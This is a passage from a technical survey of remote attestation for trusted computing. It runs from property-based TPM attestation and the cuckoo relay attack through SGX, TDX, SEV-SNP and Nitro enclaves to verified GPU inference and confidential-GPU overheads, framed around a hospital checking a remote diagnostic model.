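That version required new chips. For existing ones, Sadeghi and Stüble outlined a zero-knowledge proof. The machine obtains an ordinary quote over *S*, then proves to the verifier that the TPM has signed (*S*, *n*) and the third party has signed (*S*, *P*), with the same *S* in both. The software that builds the proof cannot make the verifier accept a false proof, but it could leak the configuration, so only the machine's owner has to trust it.

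Another variant proves that the hidden configuration is on the third party's list of approved configurations. If that list is public, a verifier can still discriminate against a system by accepting only properties whose lists exclude that system, so the third party would have to keep the list secret to prevent this.

The owner and the verifier must both trust the third party to certify only configurations that have the property. When somebody discovers a flaw in a certified system, the third party must withdraw the certificate, and the machine must not be able to keep using it. The simple solution was to issue certificates that expire quickly, but Sadeghi and Stüble called this unsatisfying.

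Bechtold's commentary *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) noted that both proposals aim to let a machine attest without disclosing its detailed configuration. One has a virtual machine check the program, so the result is only as reliable as the check. The other relies on a certifier, which can use any method, including expert judgement, and so can address properties that no automatic check covers. This lets a machine report a property privately, but leaves the harder problem of establishing the property to another organisation. Sadeghi and Stüble did not specify how the certifier should do this, beyond suggesting something like the existing schemes for certifying security products. The certifier also has to evaluate every patched version that owners might want to run.

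### The state when measured and the state later

The MITRE report by Guttman and colleagues sets out five principles for attestation. A team led by George Coker published them in a journal in 2011, and researchers usually cite that version.

- *Fresh information.* Evidence should reflect the running system, and not just the files on its disk.
- *Comprehensive information.* Measuring tools should have access to the target's full internal state.
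- *Constrained disclosure.* The target should control which measurements each appraiser receives.
- *Semantic explicitness.* An attestation should state its meaning in logical form, including which target it is about.
- *Trustworthy mechanism.* The appraiser should receive evidence that the attestation mechanism itself deserves trust.

IMA does best on the second principle and only partly meets the first. Even if the quote is recent, an entry in the list may describe a program that started weeks ago and whose memory has changed many times since.

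Even two attestations can miss a change between them. Sailer and colleagues considered a verifier that challenges a server before and after a transaction. An operator could corrupt the server after the first challenge, process the transaction, and restart the machine before the second challenge, which clears the registers so that both lists look clean.

One proposal was to use a counter in the TPM that can only go up. The BIOS would increase it at every boot, and the kernel would record its value in the measurement list. If the list from before a transaction exactly matches the start of the list from after it, the machine did not restart in between, and the later list will include any harmful program loaded during the transaction. The verifier learns this only after the transaction is over, and still learns nothing about attacks that load no file.

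The Flicker system (2008) narrowed the gap by shortening the time between measurement and result. *Trust Extension For Commodity Computers* describes how Flicker pauses the operating system, uses late launch to run one small program in isolation, and resumes the operating system when the program ends. Before resuming it, Flicker extends register 17 with hashes of the program's input and output, and then with a fixed constant so that later software cannot pass off its own values as the program's. A quote over that register identifies the program, its input and its output, which is the kind of evidence the hospital needs about a scan and an answer.

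Flicker's core had only 250 lines of code. A session took about 70 milliseconds plus the program's own running time, and the quote took another 362 to 756 milliseconds. Other software had to stop during a session but could run while the TPM produced the quote. Long sessions could make the machine lag or drop network packets, so Flicker suited brief tasks such as signing a certificate.

When one tool measures another, the principle of a trustworthy mechanism makes the order of measurement important. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2023) gives the example of a virus checker that inspects a system and a tool in the kernel that inspects the virus checker. If the virus checker runs first, malware can corrupt it so that it produces a clean report, then repair it before the kernel tool runs. If the kernel tool runs first, the malware has to corrupt the virus checker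 in the short interval between the two measurements.

A corrupted component that handles the result on its way to the appraiser may also replace a bad value with a good one. The 2023 paper gives algorithms that find every component with this opportunity, and a method for rewriting an attestation so that as few components as possible have it. Its proofs are machine-checked.

### The cuckoo attack

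Semantic explicitness requires an attestation to state which machine it describes. To meet this requirement, Sailer and colleagues assumed that the verifier already held a certificate tying the signing key to one particular computer. Parno pointed out in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) that neither the TPM specifications nor the academic literature explained how a user would get that key.

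Parno's user, Alice, wants to know whether the computer in front of her is safe. She has a small device that she trusts, such as a USB fob, which can send challenges and check the replies. She also knows that nobody has tampered with the computer's hardware. The attack works as follows:

1. Alice's device sends a nonce to the computer and asks for a quote.
2. Malware on the computer intercepts the request and forwards it over the network to a second machine, which belongs to the attacker and has loaded only approved software.
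3. The TPM in the second machine signs its own clean register values together with the nonce. The attacker sends back the quote and that TPM's certificate.
4. The malware hands them to Alice's device. The certificate, signature, nonce and register values all pass, so Alice types in her password and the malware records it.

Parno named the attack after the cuckoo, which leaves its egg in another bird's nest. The attack requires no forgery, because the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in. Alice could not protect the password by encrypting it with the key she received, because the attacker physically possesses that TPM, and its designers never promised that it would withstand physical attack. Direct anonymous attestation does not help, since it is designed to hide which TPM produced a signature.

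Parno expressed the situation as rules in predicate logic and derived a contradiction. Alice is right that her computer is physically secure, and a TPM inside a physically secure computer can be trusted. She accepts the computer's report that it contains a certain TPM because she has no other way to find out. The rules therefore imply that both the TPM and her computer can be trusted. But the TPM is really in the attacker's machine, which is not physically secure, so the rules also imply that neither the TPM nor Alice's computer, which relies on it, can be trusted. The faulty rule is the one that accepts a computer's report of which TPM it contains before establishing whether the computer can be trusted.

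Disconnecting the network does not stop the attack, because the attacker can extract the private key from a TPM of his own and include it in the malware, which then produces valid quotes without contacting anyone. Parno also thought that Alice's device could not detect the relay by timing a reply. A TPM took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied considerably. In half a second, a signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times.

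Removing the malware first would be circular, because Alice wants the attestation to find out whether her computer has any. The remaining options would give her a reliable connection to the TPM inside her computer or reliable knowledge of its key, but Parno found drawbacks in all of them.

| Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|
| A new port wired directly to the TPM | Manufacturers would have to agree on it and change their hardware |
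| An existing USB or FireWire port | Software sets up the route to the TPM, so malware can change it |
| A button that starts a trusted program | The device can be fooled if Alice plugs it in before pressing the button |
| A barcode on the case with a hash of the key | Alice needs a camera phone free of malware, and on a public machine an attacker can cover the barcode |
| The same hash printed as text | Alice has to type a complicated string correctly |
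| A BIOS that displays the key at start-up | Many BIOSes lacked protection from tampering, and Alice cannot tell which |
| A third party's certificate that ties the TPM to a machine | The third party must first solve the same problem, then describe the machine so that Alice can recognise it |

Parno judged the new port the most secure option but unlikely to appear. He considered the printed text the best of the practical options, and left a fully satisfactory solution as an open question. His later article, *Trust Extension For Commodity Computers*, expresses the same preferences.

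In *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), Fink, Sherman and colleagues returned to timing, using the example of a public kiosk whose key the user already knows. This defeats Parno's version of the attack, because the attacker's own TPM has a different key. In Fink and colleagues' version, the attacker replaces the real kiosk with an impostor that forwards every challenge to the real one. To detect this, a smart card sends many challenges in a row and compares the total time, recorded by the TPM's clock, with the time measured earlier under clean conditions. From runs of 200 exchanges, Fink and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to escape notice, which suggested that the attack would require a visible cable.

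Fink and colleagues' data give reason to doubt that a time limit would reliably catch the attacker. They measured the TPM and the smart card separately, and calculated the permitted variation, under a thousandth of a second, from the largest cluster of timings in each experiment. But the smart card's honest runs fell mainly into two clusters of about 800 runs each, 0.6 seconds apart. A limit strict enough to catch the attacker would reject about half of these runs, while one loose enough to accept them would give the attacker more than half a second of extra time. Fink and colleagues acknowledged that the clusters made false alarms likely, and they had not yet tested the whole path from card to TPM.

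The hospital is in a weaker position than Alice because it cannot read a label on a server in another company's building or vouch for the hardware. The company that could do both is the one the hospital wants to check. Relay attacks on TEEs later exploited the same weakness.

A hash identifies only the contents of a file when it was measured. To learn more, a verifier has to rely on a trusted party or component. Haldar and colleagues relied on a virtual machine to establish how a program behaves, while Sadeghi and Stüble relied on a certifier. A verifier needs the same kind of assurance to know which computer the TPM is in.

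## Enclaves and confidential virtual machines, 2013 to 2023

A TPM can record every program that a server loads, but it cannot protect one program from another. A malicious kernel can read and change any process's memory, so a verifier had to trust all the recorded software before it could trust one program. Flicker avoided this only by pausing the operating system. Processor makers then built chips that isolate and measure a program while everything else keeps running, so the verifier no longer has to trust the host's operating system.

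*Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) described Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which run part of an application in a protected region of memory called an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's data in the machine's memory chips. It is also designed to prevent all other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines on a shared computer), from reading or altering the enclave, though the host can still stop it. The verifier has to trust the processor's hardware and firmware and the software inside the enclave. Processors with SGX went on sale in 2015.

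### Measuring an enclave

The host's untrusted software loads the enclave into memory, so the processor has to record what that software loads. For each page, a fixed-size block of memory, the processor logs the contents, the position within the enclave and the security flags. It stores the SHA-256 hash of this log in a register called MRENCLAVE, which it locks before the enclave runs any code. If the host changes a page or loads the right pages in the wrong order, the value differs. The host's BIOS, kernel and drivers do not affect this value, so the verifier needs one reference value for the program instead of hundreds for the machine.

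A second register, MRSIGNER, identifies the developer. The developer signs a certificate that contains the expected MRENCLAVE value. The processor checks the signature and compares the expected value with the measured one. If both checks pass, it stores a hash of the developer's public key in MRSIGNER, so all enclaves signed with the same key have the same MRSIGNER value.

### From a local report to a signed quote

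The processor can authenticate an enclave to another enclave on the same machine with a secret key that never leaves the chip. An outside party has no access to that key and needs a digital signature instead. Intel therefore supplies a special program, the Quoting Enclave, which checks the local evidence and signs it for outsiders. Anati and colleagues' exchange works as follows:

1. The outside party sends a nonce, which the application passes to its enclave.
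2. The enclave generates a key pair and writes a short manifest containing its response to the nonce and the public key. It then hashes the manifest.
3. The enclave gives this hash to the processor, which returns a local report. The report contains MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, the enclave's attributes, the processor's security version and the hash, together with a message authentication code.
4. The application hands the report to the Quoting Enclave, which obtains the secret key from the processor and recomputes the code. A match shows that an enclave on the same machine requested the report.
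5. The Quoting Enclave replaces the code with a signature. Intel calls the result a quote, as in a TPM.
6. The outside party checks the signature, the manifest's hash, the response to its nonce and the measurements.

With *d* for the manifest's hash, *k* for the processor's secret key and *sk* for the Quoting Enclave's signing key, the two pieces of evidence are:

report = (MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, attributes, *d*), with MAC(*k*, report)

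quote = report, with Sign(*sk*, report)

The host carries all these messages and can drop them, but it cannot alter one without detection. Intel ties the signing key to the processor's firmware version, so a verifier can reject quotes from machines that lack a security fix.

### From Intel's service to certificates

Early SGX quotes used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), an extension of direct anonymous attestation. Verifiers sent the quotes to an Intel service, which checked them and returned a signed answer. Intel wrote in *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) that it had started this free service after seeing how few services existed for TPM attestation. Production applications nevertheless needed a commercial licence from Intel.

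Under this arrangement, Intel took part in every verification. Intel's guide to the replacement lists three objections: some organisations did not want to outsource trust decisions, peer-to-peer networks did not want a single point of verification, and some environments had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy properties.

Intel introduced the replacement, a set of software called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), in 2018. The Quoting Enclave now signs with an ordinary key pair. A second Intel enclave certifies that key with another key belonging to the machine, and Intel issues a certificate for the machine's key. The verifier follows the chain from Intel's root to the machine's key, then to the Quoting Enclave's key, and finally to the quote. Intel still supplies certificates, revocation lists and information about current firmware, but a verifier can keep copies and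 check quotes itself. Intel shut down the EPID service on 2 April 2025.

The change gave customers control over the check, but they still depended on Intel. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, documentation for a privacy product built on SGX, notes that Intel knows the root provisioning key in every processor, from which the machine's certification key is derived. Customers have to trust Intel to guard these keys and use them only as documented.

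### Enclosing a whole virtual machine

An enclave cannot make system calls or use hardware directly, so developers had to split their applications into trusted and untrusted parts. According to Ménétrey and colleagues, most early versions also limited enclaves to about 93.5 megabytes of memory, far less than a large model's weights occupy. A server version released in 2021 raised the limit to 512 gigabytes but dropped protection against attackers who physically tamper with memory or restore its old contents.

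A confidential virtual machine encloses an application together with its operating system, so the application does not have to be split. AMD developed this design over three generations. The first encrypted a virtual machine's memory, the second also encrypted its processor state, and the third, SEV-SNP, detects a hypervisor's attempts to alter, replay or rearrange the memory. Intel introduced its version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), in its fourth-generation Xeon server processors. Amazon's AWS Nitro Enclaves are stripped-down virtual machines attached to a customer's rented server, and Amazon's hypervisor isolates them.

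*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how TDX measures a confidential virtual machine. As the hypervisor loads the machine's initial memory, an Intel-signed program called the TDX Module extends a register, MRTD, with hashes of the pages' addresses and contents. These pages normally contain only the virtual firmware, which does the job of a BIOS. After this initial load, MRTD can no longer change. The firmware and later software record what they load in four run-time measurement registers (RTMRs), which start at zero and follow the TPM's extend rule, using the longer SHA-384 hash.

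A TDX machine therefore has its own measured boot. The first register covers firmware settings. Cheng and colleagues assign the kernel, its initial files and its boot parameters to the second. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, place the initial files and boot parameters in the third. A verifier must use the layout that the machine's firmware follows. The last register is available to applications. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) uses it to record the configuration and public key of a program that manages attestation for other workloads.

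SEV-SNP has one launch measurement and no run-time registers. *AMD SEV-SNP* gives the rule for each page of initial memory as:

digest_new = SHA-384(digest_old, H(contents), address, page type, permissions)

The report also has a HOST_DATA field, which the hypervisor fills at launch. The hypervisor is untrusted, but a verifier can check the field's value because it is part of the signed report. Microsoft's Azure cloud uses the field for container groups. The customer writes a policy that lists the permitted programs and commands, and the policy's hash goes into HOST_DATA. A program inside the virtual machine compares the policy it receives with that hash. If the host substitutes both the policy and the hash, the verifier will find an unexpected value in the report.

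An owner can also give AMD's hardware a signed statement of the expected measurement before launch. If the measured value differs, the hardware does not start the virtual machine. The hardware can therefore block unexpected software, as secure boot does, as well as record what was loaded, as measured boot does.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured at launch | MRTD: initial memory, normally the virtual firmware | MEASUREMENT: initial memory and processor state | PCR0: enclave image; PCR1: kernel and start-up files; PCR2: application |
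| Extended while running | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None | None of the six registers AWS lists |
| Owner or host information | MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | HOST_DATA, hash of the owner's identity key | PCR3: parent server's access role; PCR4: parent server's ID; PCR8: image-signing certificate |
| Signer | Intel's quoting enclave | AMD's on-chip Secure Processor | Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor |
| Root of the certificates | Intel | AMD | AWS |

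*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the two owner fields in the TDX column as hashes, one of the owner's identity and the other of owner-specific settings. The list of Nitro registers comes from AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, which also warns that an enclave started in debug mode reports all-zero registers.

A verifier who knows PCRs from the TPM, where PCR0 holds a measurement of the firmware, can misread those of a Nitro Enclave, where PCR0 holds a measurement of the whole enclave image. Amazon also offers a virtual TPM, NitroTPM, for ordinary rented servers. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, its PCR0 and PCR1 always hold constants so that Amazon can update the early boot code. A verifier therefore can't check that code by comparing these two registers with reference values.

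In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits reported another problem. Amazon computes PCR0 over the parts of the image joined end to end with no separators, so someone could move bytes from the start of one part to the end of the part before it without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this but advised checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well.

The same firm stressed that Amazon owns both the signing key and the infrastructure. With SGX, Intel signs the evidence and a different company usually runs the machine. The difference matters if the hospital is worried about Amazon reading its scans, because Amazon is then vouching for itself. If the hospital instead distrusts a diagnostic company that rents its servers from Amazon, Amazon's signature is useful evidence, since Amazon is a third party with no obvious reason to hide a substituted model.

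### How much code lies inside

An SGX enclave can be small, although it relies on a lot of processor microcode and on Intel's own enclaves. A confidential virtual machine includes an operating system. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) estimates that the software in a Nitro Enclave runs to millions of lines because each enclave contains a Linux kernel. The paper presents a competing design with 40,000 to 60,000 lines of trusted code. For comparison, the Xen hypervisor has about 200,000 lines and the small seL4 kernel has tens of thousands.

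TDX adds Intel's code below the virtual machine. The verifier relies on the TDX Module, the programs that load it and the SGX enclaves that sign the quote. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that the module, its loaders and the processor each have a security version number, so a verifier can set a minimum for each.

The larger boundary brings back the problem IMA tried to solve. As *The Road to Trust* (2024) argues, a full operating system can create and run new code at any time, and an attacker who takes over the kernel can interfere with every application. The paper proposes NestedSGX, which uses AMD's privilege levels to create enclaves within the virtual machine, so that an application inside an enclave no longer has to trust the kernel.

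The launch measurement may also cover much less than the boundary encloses. On SEV-SNP it typically covers only the virtual firmware. Engineers extended it by placing hashes of the kernel, its initial files and its command line inside the firmware, which checks each component before using it. The command line can carry a hash that covers a whole disk, and the kernel checks each block of the disk against it. The signed measurement then also covers any model weights stored on that disk. Without these additions, the hospital could receive a valid report that didn't cover the virtual machine's operating system or model.

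The security of confidential virtual machines also depends on whoever has physical access to the server. The threat model in *AMD SEV-SNP* treats a cloud company as untrusted in its role as hypervisor operator but assumes that the same company will not attack the running hardware.

### A public key in the report data

In Anati and colleagues' exchange, the software inside the enclave writes the manifest hash *d* into a field that Intel originally called user data and that held 256 bits. In TDX and SEV-SNP, the field is called report data and holds 512 bits. Nearly every proposal for attesting AI uses this field, because it lets a program attach a result to evidence of the program's identity.

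Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, use it to attach a public key. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects connections to websites. A normal TLS certificate links a key to a domain name, but a client of an enclave wants to know whether the key belongs to a particular program. The enclave generates a key pair (*pk*, *sk*) when it starts and sets:

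*d* = H(*pk*)

It requests a quote containing *d* and has Intel's service check it, as was necessary in 2018. It then puts Intel's signed answer into a certificate that it signs itself. A client that connects makes four checks:

1. The certificate of Intel's service leads to the Intel root that the client already trusts.
2. The signature on Intel's answer is valid.
3. The hash of the public key in this TLS connection equals *d*.
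4. MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER have the expected values.

The TLS exchange shows that the server holds *sk*. If all the checks pass, the client concludes that its encrypted connection ends inside the expected enclave. An operator who forwards a quote from a genuine enclave still cannot read the client's data, because the client encrypts it for a key that only the enclave holds. This defence against the cuckoo attack fails if somebody extracts a processor's signing key.

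The processor's signature established only that a program with a certain measurement had submitted the value *d*. The processor did not check that *d* was the hash of a key, that the enclave had generated the key, or that the private key *sk* had stayed inside. A badly written program could accept a key pair from the host, hash the public key and receive a valid quote, and the host could then read every message. Knauth and colleagues therefore tell users to inspect the source code to check that the private key never leaves the enclave.

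The same holds for anything else a program puts there. If the hospital's server submitted H(scan || answer), the signature would bind those two items to the program's measurement, but whether the tested model computed the answer from the scan would depend on the program's code. The processor would also sign the hash of the sentence "this model is 99% accurate" if a program submitted it.

The field can also carry a nonce, or the hash of a longer document that lists many claims. Knauth and colleagues left out the client's nonce because a server that starts once and serves many clients would otherwise need a new quote for each. They relied instead on the date in Intel's response and suggested renewing the quote about once a day.

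Some customers cannot fill the field. On the Azure SEV-SNP machines that Eisoldt and colleagues examined, a Microsoft software layer requests the hardware report at start-up, fills the field with a hash that covers its virtual TPM's key, and stores the report. The customer can later read the stored report but cannot add a nonce to it. The customer depends on the virtual TPM, which is closed Microsoft software, for later evidence.

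### Where the expected values come from

In all these designs, the verifier compares a hash with a reference value. The most independent way to obtain that value is to compile the published source code and compute the hash. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source gets the same bytes. A timestamp in a file, a library without a fixed version or a compiler with variable output is enough to change the hash.

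Trail of Bits compared hashes for the ready-made components that Amazon supplies for Nitro Enclaves. The start-up program and a driver each had three different hashes: one for the installed copy, one for the copy in Amazon's public repository and one for the version Trail of Bits built from source. The mismatch isn't evidence of tampering, but to rule it out, a customer has to analyse the programs' machine code or trust Amazon. Intel publishes the TDX Module's source, but Cheng and colleagues note that customers must still trust that the signed version matches it.

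When customers cannot rebuild a component, they can use a vendor manifest, a list of expected measurements from the supplier. A manifest helps detect changes made by others, but not a back door that the supplier included. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Google's virtual firmware was closed source, so customers could only compare its measurement with a value from Google. The firmware on AWS's SEV-SNP machines was open source and reproducible, but it was the only software measured there, and Amazon altered customers' disk images with a closed tool before launch.

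A verifier can also accept a signer instead of an exact hash, by checking MRSIGNER, Nitro's PCR8 or the owner's key in a SEV-SNP report. The verifier then doesn't have to update its list of hashes after every patch, but it will also accept any other program the key's holder signs. If the hospital accepts any software signed by the diagnostic company, it must again trust the company about what that software does.

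Finally, the verifier can delegate the comparison to a service. Intel now offers one called Trust Authority, although it wrote in 2018 that it did not intend to build one. Microsoft's service, Azure Attestation, runs in an SGX enclave, so customers can attest the verifier. But the service's source code is closed, and Microsoft provides the only reference value for the enclave.

Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and found that all of them required customers to trust at least one company other than the chip maker. They acknowledge that this matters less when several organisations pool their data and regard the cloud provider as neutral. But Germany's certification body for digital health, gematik, requires TEEs for systems such as electronic patient records so that the infrastructure provider cannot reach the cryptographic keys. A hospital with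 the same requirement using one of these services would have to trust the provider's unverified software to enforce it.

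## Machine learning on attested processors and GPUs, from 2016

Researchers started running machine learning inside enclaves soon after SGX went on sale. In 2016 Ohrimenko and colleagues used a shared enclave to train a model on data pooled from several owners, who could check the enclave's attestation before sending it the keys to their data. Chiron (2018) ran a cloud company's secret training code in an enclave, inside a sandbox that stopped the code from leaking the customer's data. The attestation identified the sandbox. Myelin (2018) attested a small compiled program that trained a model on data from several owners. DeepAttest (2019) used a TEE on the device to check the model's weights for a hidden fingerprint before letting the model run.

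Neural networks normally run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications at once. SGX protects only code on the main processor, so a model that ran entirely inside an enclave could not use a GPU. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) put the slowdown at a factor of 50 or more. To reduce it, they sent most of the work to an untrusted GPU and checked its answers inside the enclave.

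### Checking a GPU that nobody trusts

A neural network is a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to every number in the result. In VGG16, an image-recognition network, the non-linear functions took about 1.5% of the computation. Slalom runs these functions in the enclave and the matrix multiplications on the GPU.

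To check a product, the enclave uses an algorithm that Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the GPU returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*. The enclave draws a secret random vector *s* and tests whether

*Cs* = *A*(*Bs*)

A correct product always passes. For *n*-by-*n* matrices, the test takes 3*n*² multiplications, while the usual way of computing *AB* takes *n*³.

Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the enclave draws *s* = (2, 3), it finds *Bs* = (28, 38) and *A*(*Bs*) = (104, 236). The first row of the GPU's result gives 19 × 2 + 22 × 3 = 104, which matches, and the second row must give 236.

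| Second row from the GPU | Multiplied by *s* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 43, 50 | 86 + 150 = 236 | Passes, and is correct |
| 43, 51 | 86 + 153 = 239 | Fails |
| 46, 48 | 92 + 144 = 236 | Passes, but is wrong |

The row (46, 48) passes because its errors, +3 and −2, happen to cancel for this *s*. A dishonest operator could arrange that only by guessing *s*. If the enclave draws each entry of *s* from *N* possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*N*, and *k* independent tests reduce this bound to 1/*N*^*k*. Slalom uses about a million values and tests each layer twice. For a 50-layer network, Tramèr and Boneh calculate that a wrong result has a less than 1 in 22 billion chance of passing.

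One test takes 12 multiplications for 2-by-2 matrices, compared with 8 to compute the product, but for 2,048-by-2,048 matrices it takes 12.6 million compared with 8.6 billion. In measurements inside an enclave, checking a product of up to that size, with enough repetitions for the required certainty, was only four to eight times as fast as computing it.

Slalom further reduces the enclave's work by computing part of the test in advance. The weights *W* do not change while the model is in use, so the enclave can compute *Ws* once and store it. For an input *x* and a claimed output *y*, it only compares *y*·*s* with *x*·(*Ws*). This cut the memory that VGG16 needed in the enclave from 550 megabytes to 36, which mattered because SGX then reserved only 128 megabytes. Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as a network running wholly in the enclave.

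The enclave can also hide the input *x* from the GPU by adding a random mask *r* to it. A linear layer *f* satisfies *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), so the enclave recovers *f*(*x*) by subtracting *f*(*r*), which it computed beforehand. With masking, the gain fell to between 4 and 11 times. The host can still see the weights, so Slalom does not suit a developer who wants to keep a model secret from the company running it.

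Slalom lets a verifier rely on arithmetic done by a GPU that nobody attested. The quote covers only the program in the enclave, but that program tests the GPU's products and rejects wrong ones. The test needs exact arithmetic, so Slalom rounds weights and inputs to whole numbers, which lowers accuracy by less than 0.5%. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, partly because the weights change after every batch and the stored values of *Ws* go out of date.

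### What attention layers need

Language models contain attention layers, which compare each token (a word or part of one) with the tokens before it. The table of comparison scores grows with the square of the prompt's length, and the layer computes the exponential of every score. Slalom would send the whole table from the GPU to the TEE for this step, then back to the GPU for the next.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, leave both steps on the GPU and add two tests. One is a version of Freivalds' test for ordinary floating-point numbers. It draws *s* from a normal distribution and accepts small differences, because rounding makes honest results vary slightly. The other test covers the exponentials. If the GPU has correctly computed *y*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) for each score *z*ᵢ in a row, then for any secret whole numbers *a*ᵢ

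log(∏ *y*ᵢ^*a*ᵢ) = ∑ *a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

The TEE therefore computes one logarithm per row instead of one exponential per score. On a TDX machine with a 6,000-token prompt, the first token of the answer arrived 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as with Slalom's division of labour. When the models wrote 10,000 tokens, each token took roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time.

The method works with any GPU, but its guarantee is weaker because an operator can introduce errors below the tolerance without being detected. Chen and colleagues set the tolerance from honest runs, and they argue that language models withstand errors of this size.

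### A GPU with its own device key

NVIDIA took another route and built a TEE into the GPU, starting with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published little about how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the design together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. The GPU works only with a confidential virtual machine such as TDX or SEV-SNP provides. It attests itself as follows:

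1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key, and the device identity key signs a certificate for that key.
3. The verifier, typically a program in the virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
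4. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records with hashes of firmware and configuration, and it names the firmware and driver versions.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. If they match, the virtual machine's user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

According to *EnclaveX* (2026), this lets a relying party conclude that it is dealing with a genuine Hopper GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA vouches for the chip and the reference values. Most of the firmware is closed, so a customer cannot rebuild it to compute the expected hashes independently.

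Data in the GPU's memory must be unencrypted while the GPU works on it, so a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of that memory and from most control registers. Gu and colleagues scanned the register space from outside and found that 99.78% of the fields read as zero in confidential mode. Another 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what those fields do.

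Data also has to cross the connection between the processor and the GPU, which the host controls. When the GPU starts, its driver in the virtual machine sets up a session with it, and the two agree on a master secret from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts data before placing it in a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts and checks it.

Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable. A malicious host could alter some of this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which might partly undermine the integrity of the computation. The researchers reported the gaps to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too.

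### Tying the GPU's report to the processor's

A verifier in the hospital's position now needs two reports, Intel's or AMD's for the virtual machine and NVIDIA's for the GPU. Both reports could be valid even if they came from different buildings, so the verifier also needs evidence that the virtual machine is using that GPU.

Software inside the virtual machine can do this with report data, the field that the attested program fills. The hospital sends a nonce *n*. The program obtains the GPU's signed report *R*, checks it, and requests a quote with

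report data = H(*n* || *R*)

The hospital checks both signatures, both sets of measurements and the hash. It then knows that the measured program submitted this GPU report after the hospital chose *n*. To conclude that the program also uses this GPU, the hospital must rely on the program and its driver to check that their encrypted session ends in the chip that signed *R*. If they skip that check, a host can attach one GPU and relay another's report, as in the cuckoo attack.

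PAL\*M, a framework by Chantasantitam and colleagues, combines evidence in roughly this way on an H100 and a TDX machine. The evidence includes the GPU's attestation token, so a verifier would notice if the host supplied a GPU without a TEE. They also used an automated tool to prove properties of their protocol, but the proof treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single trusted unit. It does not model a host that reassigns the GPU, and the threat model excludes someone physically swapping it. Attackers later forged GPU evidence, which makes the protocol's security depend more on the single-unit assumption.

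### What confidential mode costs

Published overheads range from about 1% to well over 100%, depending on the chip, the software and the task. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two language models on a rented H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used the B200, from the generation after the H100. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) used the faster B300.

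| GPU and source | Task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Wang and colleagues | Answering at a fixed request rate | First token 22–28% later; 15–17% fewer tokens per second |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | Answering, tuned software | Under 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | Answering, standard software | 30–40% |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
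| B300, Yin and Wang | Answering at a low request rate | 1% fewer tokens per second |
| B300, Yin and Wang | Answering at full load | 13–28% fewer tokens per second |
| B300, Yin and Wang | Reloading a saved conversation state | First token 131% later |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the throughput with confidential computing on, while the table divides by the throughput with it off. They work for Mozilla, whereas the B200 and B300 results come from companies in the confidential computing business. Yin and Wang also caution that their headline numbers come from single runs.

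The GPU itself hardly slows down. On the B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands in and out of the GPU. Yin and Wang found that the speed of copying data to the GPU through one software connection dropped from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and that copies that normally overlap had to run one after another. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU a command took 15.7 microseconds, up from 3.5.

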